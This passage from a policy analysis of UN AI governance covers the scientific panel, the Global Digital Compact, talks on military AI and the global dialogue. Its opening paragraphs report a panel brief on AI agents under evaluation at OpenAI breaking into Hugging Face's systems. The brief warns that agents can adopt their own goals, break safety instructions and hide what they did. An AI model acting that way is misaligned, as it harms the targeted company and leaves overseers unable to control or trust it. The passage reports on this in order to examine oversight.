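On September 21, 2026, the panel released its first thematic brief, about a security breach that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel described its findings in an announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to Bengio, three conditions for losing control of an AI system were present together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

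The members concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They didn't predict a severe loss of control, but they didn't take the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. They said AI developers could adapt the incident reporting and independent scrutiny used in aviation and medicine.

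This brief is the closest the panel has come to the rapid advice that the program wanted in 2023. However, the members chose the subject themselves, and governments have no procedure for sending them a question and getting a prompt answer. Thematic briefs are faster to produce but, Oweke notes, receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this one as an "advance unedited version." The members also cannot require a company to hand over records, which matters more when studying a single incident than when surveying published research.

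### Independence and legitimacy

Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He knows the talks well, but he represented one side in them. His bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence. The outcome was closer to what the wealthier countries wanted. The Secretary-General has to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, but governments have no formal control over what the members write.

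Negotiators agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Even so, Council on Foreign Relations fellow Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big U.S. technology firms. They can't outvote the other 36, but they could have more influence on subjects where their employers hold most of the knowledge. Without them, the panel would have had less of that knowledge. The requirement to disclose conflicts of interest is a reasonable compromise, provided the panel also decides when a member with a conflict should stay out of drafting.

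Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own staff. Oweke describes UN bodies competing for mandates as donations shrink, and says that governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates a secretariat that includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The same three organizations reviewed candidates for the panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval.

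The panel's lack of agreed procedures is a less visible weakness. Governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, Oweke writes, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel would make its rules. After the vote in February, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. Without published rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise among the members.

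An alternative design would have given governments a formal role. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative while negotiations were underway, recommended a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The experts would have no direct ties to industry or government, but each of four more specialized working groups could include up to three people with industry ties. The council could change the annual report by a two-thirds vote, add dissenting footnotes and approve the final text.

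That plan is closer to the IPCC than either the program's design or the panel that governments created. It might have made governments take the annual report more seriously, but it would have let two-thirds of the council rewrite a finding that the experts considered sound. It would have affected urgent work less, because Morse and colleagues would have let working groups release preliminary drafts without the council's approval. A council also probably would not have satisfied the United States, which objected to the UN's role in AI governance as well as to the panel's composition.

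A separate panel fits the Carnegie Endowment's idea of a regime complex. It can inform national regulators, other UN bodies and the global dialogue without belonging to any of them, though no specific body has to act on its findings.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of an IPCC for AI predates the program's proposal. Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on AI, modeled on the IPCC, in December 2018, and the project became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. In its 2023 report, the program credits "the partnership on AI" with groundwork for its own proposed panel, apparently meaning either the Global Partnership or a nonprofit with a similar name.

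On the website of the UN Information Center in Washington, Minkara instead calls the panel "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. That is probably too simple, since the panel was in the draft Compact before the advisory body released its final report. But the advisory body had an official role in the process, which the program lacked.

The best evidence for the program's influence is its own statement in the 2024 report that members of its ImPact Coalition "actively contributed to consultations" on setting up the panel. The statement does not identify any wording that negotiators changed as a result. In the same report, Ponzio and Yusuf wrote that they had recommended in 2023 that the advisory body construct the panel. This is stronger than their original suggestion, which was that the body could work out the technical set-up.

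The text includes none of the program's more unusual ideas, such as the wider remit over digital technology, the rapid answers to officials or the link to an agency. Some of these would probably have survived if the program had shaped the text. The features the two designs share, mainly expert assessments for governments, could have come from anyone who had the IPCC in mind. The program may still have helped by keeping the idea of a panel in front of diplomats during the negotiations, but the public record doesn't show whether the panel would have been different without it.

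## The Global Digital Compact, the Pact and the global dialogue

One clause of the Compact covers the scientific panel. Most of the rest concerns internet access, digital skills, data and human rights online. This emphasis suited the program, which wanted governments to use the Compact as a development plan for technology and leave regulation to the proposed agency. Governments adopted much of the development agenda but few ways to check on each other. They also kept military AI out of the Compact. They agreed to a global dialogue on AI, which first met in July 2026.

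### A development goal for technology

In 2015, UN members adopted seventeen Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans, with 2030 as the main deadline. By 2023, the world was on track to meet only 15 percent of the goals' targets. In the Stimson Center's *Building Shared Futures* (2023), the cooperation report that introduced the agency, Yusuf and her co-authors argued that the Compact could speed up progress if governments treated it as an "integrated" goal on technology.

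They found 25 targets that already mention technology, spread over fourteen of the Sustainable Development Goals, and proposed that the Compact gather these in one place rather than add an eighteenth goal. The Compact would also add targets for subjects that governments had overlooked in 2015, such as beneficial uses of AI, and attach indicators to measure progress. Each government would then write the targets into its national plans and report on them in its voluntary national review, the progress report that countries already present to the UN.

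This was a sensible use of a non-binding agreement because it required no new treaty, and a poor country could cite an agreed target when it asked for help. But the existing targets show that measurement alone achieves little. One of the 25 called for affordable internet access for everyone in the least developed countries by 2020, yet most people there were still offline in 2023. Progress on AI would also be harder to measure than internet connections, and the chapter gives no example of what an AI target would measure.

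### What governments adopted

The Global Digital Compact, which the United Nations published in September 2024, has five objectives: closing digital divides, widening the digital economy, making online spaces safe and respectful of human rights, governing data responsibly, and improving the international governance of AI. Nearly every commitment is followed by the numbers of the Sustainable Development Goals it supports. For example, a commitment to find ways to fund internet connections for the 2.6 billion people still offline supports goals 1 (poverty) and 9 (infrastructure).

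The text comes close to the program's idea on internet access. Governments committed to develop targets and indicators by 2030 and to include them in national development strategies. They also aimed for a 50 percent increase in the data available for monitoring the goals. These similarities do not prove that negotiators borrowed from the program, since UN diplomats were already using the goals as a common reference point.

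The AI objective is much looser. Its commitments have no deadline, while most others in the Compact are due by 2030. Governments agreed to share best practices, help developing countries build AI capacity and promote human oversight. Apart from the panel and the dialogue, their most concrete step was to ask the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to pay for that capacity, taking into account the advisory body's idea of a global fund.

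Governments also left out the reporting the program wanted. They promised to carry out the Compact at home while "respecting national policies and priorities," but they did not have to write a plan for it or include it in their national reviews. They asked the Secretary-General to map who was doing what, gave existing UN forums a part in reviewing progress, and scheduled one high-level review. Companies can choose to endorse the Compact. A government that ignores it probably risks only slight embarrassment at the review.

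### Military AI

The Compact applies only "in the non-military domain." That limit probably made agreement easier, because the major military powers guard their freedom to develop weapons. It also leaves a large gap, since the same model, running on the same chips, can help a hospital or an army. A government could keep a project outside the Compact by giving it to the defense ministry, even if the project's most serious risks had nothing to do with combat.

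The program had made separate proposals on weapons. In their 2023 report for the Stimson Center, Yusuf and her co-authors called for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human intervention. They distinguished three levels of human control: a person must approve each attack, can interrupt a machine that acts on its own, or has no part in the decision. At a minimum, they wanted to ban the third for nuclear weapons, where a software error could start a war. They thought a successful nuclear ban could build enough trust for wider restrictions.

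They also proposed that every AI-controlled weapon carry a "digital advocate," software that would hold it to the laws of war. If the weapon lost contact with its operators, the advocate would force it to comply. Otherwise, the advocate would warn the operators when an order seemed likely to break the law. The co-authors hoped that governments unwilling to reveal a weapon's full source code might still share the advocate's code.

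The idea has some practical problems. The laws of war prohibit attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage expected, and experienced lawyers can disagree about what is excessive. A programmer would have to turn that judgment into instructions. The advocate would also depend on the weapon's sensors, so if they misidentified a bus as a troop carrier, the advocate could approve an attack on it. A rival government that had read the shared code would still need a way to confirm that the weapon was running it.

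The program also disagrees in principle with Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign that wants a treaty guaranteeing meaningful human control over the use of force. A digital advocate would matter most when people had lost control of a weapon, so the program's treaty would tolerate some weapons outside human control. The program's version might be easier to negotiate, but it would permit more.

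Governments adopted neither version at the summit. In the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, they agreed to "advance with urgency discussions" on autonomous weapons, with the aim of developing an instrument "without prejudging its nature." They reaffirmed that the laws of war apply to all weapons and promised to keep assessing the risks of military AI. The Pact does not mention AI in its action on nuclear weapons or digital advocates in its action on new technologies. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots*, objections from a few countries, including Russia, India, Britain and the United States, made the text weaker than earlier drafts.

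The discussions have since moved slowly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by 2026. At the convention's review conference that November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate," Løvold reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status unsettled, much as the Pact had done two years earlier. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

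Looser agreements have also struggled to attract signatories. At a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of twenty principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Neither the United States nor China signed. Given that record, a Compact that covered military AI might well have had no AI objective.

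### What the dialogue is for

The global dialogue is an annual UN meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss civilian AI policy. In its August 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly gave the dialogue seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of different countries' rules. Sessions alternate between Geneva and New York, alongside UN meetings that many delegates would attend anyway.

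The panel assesses the science, and ministers and others discuss its findings at the dialogue. Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and afterward write a summary of what they heard. The summary does not commit the governments that spoke. Governments do not negotiate a treaty at the dialogue, and it has no power to license a model or fine a company.

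The second session, in May 2027, will be closer to a negotiation. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the Compact's review and could influence later agreements, but the resolution does not make them binding.

The program supported a dialogue because existing discussions left many countries out. It noted that 118 member states belonged to none of the seven major AI initiatives, a count the advisory body also gave in *Governing AI for Humanity*. The seven include the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit. Only the G7 members belonged to all seven.

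That is a strong argument for a forum with open membership, but a weaker measure of power, because signing the Bletchley declaration gave a country no control over what AI companies built. Ponzio and Yusuf wanted the dialogue to lead to something with more authority, and hoped it would consider the International AI Agency. The General Assembly's list of subjects includes no new institution, although a government could still raise one.

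### What a seat is worth

Imagine a low-income country that belonged to none of the seven initiatives. A foreign company's chatbot has become popular with teenagers there, and it sometimes gives them dangerous advice in a local language in which the company has barely tested it.

At the dialogue, the country's technology minister can describe the problem to other governments and industry representatives. Regulators elsewhere may have seen something similar and can share their tests. The ministry can send evidence to the co-chairs during the earlier consultations, and donors may pay for its staff to travel. The country's ambassador could also become a co-chair. El Salvador held one of the two posts in 2026, and Saint Kitts and Nevis will hold one in 2027. In the talks on common understandings, the government can press for child protection as a priority, whereas it had no comparable say in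 the initiatives that left it out.

But it still can't make the company test the chatbot in the local language or hand over its records, and it has no new money to hire evaluators. If the company's representative promises to look into the matter and does nothing, the minister may wait most of a year for the next session. The program's agency could not have compelled the company either, but it would have had staff to follow up and to alert other regulators.

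If the government decides to build its own model instead, it will need computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel's first report, which found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries combined. The government can use its seat at the dialogue to ask for a share, but another government or a company would have to provide it.

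### The program's ideas after the summit

The program's network returned to the Compact in March 2025 with *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, in which Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025) tried to connect the Compact with the Declaration on Future Generations. They drew on two roundtables about carrying out the Declaration, which Britain's UN mission had hosted in October 2024. The Global Challenges Foundation paid for the brief, which represents only its authors' views.

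One of their two proposals was a Global AI Foresight Network, which would bring together governments, businesses and researchers to prepare for several possible futures. Members might write scenarios, watch for early signs of new risks, or start from an outcome they wanted and work backward to the policies it would require. The network would complement the scientific panel, which mostly assesses existing research, because policymakers often have to act before there is much research to assess. It would also be cheap to start, but its members would need a way to get busy regulators to use their scenarios.

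The second proposal, an Earth Stewardship Initiative, is more ambitious. The program had previously suggested turning the UN's Trusteeship Council, which finished its work on former colonial territories in 1994, into a council for shared resources such as the oceans and the atmosphere. Yusuf and her co-authors wanted to extend that council's role to "global public goods," including AI. It would map the institutions in charge, show the long-term effects of their decisions and advise the UN and the G20. Formally giving the Trusteeship Council this purpose would probably require amending the UN Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council can block.

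The description of AI as a public good is also doubtful. Economists use the term for things that it is hard to stop anyone from using, such as clean air. Yusuf and colleagues argued that AI is freely accessible to anyone online. Some models are, but companies charge for their best ones and can refuse to serve a country, and governments can also intervene. Tanner and colleagues reported that by July 2026, even U.S. partners wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, after the U.S. government had held up the release of one.

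The brief leaves out the International AI Agency. Five months later, Ponzio was promoting the agency again, so people associated with the program were proposing both modest networks and a large new organization. The General Assembly's resolution that August included none of these proposals. Since then, the program has mostly monitored the dialogue as part of its wider tracking of the Pact.

### The first session

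The president of the General Assembly launched the dialogue in New York on September 25, 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first full session took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries. Thirty member states therefore sent no delegation, but turnout was still far broader than at the meetings the program had criticized.

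Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group in the consultations to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Many developing countries have few computers and few AI specialists, and their governments may see exclusion from the technology as a more immediate problem than an accident at a company in California. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the co-chairs, described member states as "eager to finally have a say".

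The United States took part at a working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. This was milder than the American vote against the panel's members in February, but it offered the UN little. The European Union's representative stressed independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres again asked for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech, a subject the dialogue cannot take up.

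China put its effort into its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai less than two weeks after the Geneva session, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials presented it as a way for countries to build their own AI capacity. Experts at a private Brookings discussion on July 23 saw few firm commitments in it and noted that no Western and few African countries had joined. The United States has also been gathering partners through Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Some of the program's 118 countries may now belong to one of these groups, but the program did not intend inclusion to mean a seat in a forum organized by one of the two leading AI powers.

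The co-chairs published their summary on September 8. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement they found: AI has great promise if governments also weigh its risks; countries still differ widely in computing power, skills and institutions; AI developers and users must respect human rights and protect children; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to these points, which leave open who should pay for computing power and what a company must do before it releases a model.

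New York University's Center on International Cooperation had hoped for a more structured dialogue. In January, its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a sequenced roadmap for international AI governance. The center's later assessment, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), credits the first session with testing the format and finding broad areas of agreement. But it argues that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it hard for countries to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The Stimson program had emphasized inclusiveness as a source of legitimacy but had less to offer on the difficulty it creates.

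The experts at the Brookings discussion were also cautiously positive. Several thought the panel's report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and more than one called the session the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and worried about the UN's coming change of leadership. They expected little from the General Assembly that September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. As diplomats gathered in New York, researchers and technology executives were arguing in public over whether to slow AI development, a question the co-chairs' four points do not cover.

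One speaker at the discussion said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra. The program had wanted its agency to do much the same work with a permanent staff. For now, a two-day meeting and two ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, have that task. The ambassadors have until May 2027 to find common understandings that both the United States and China will accept.
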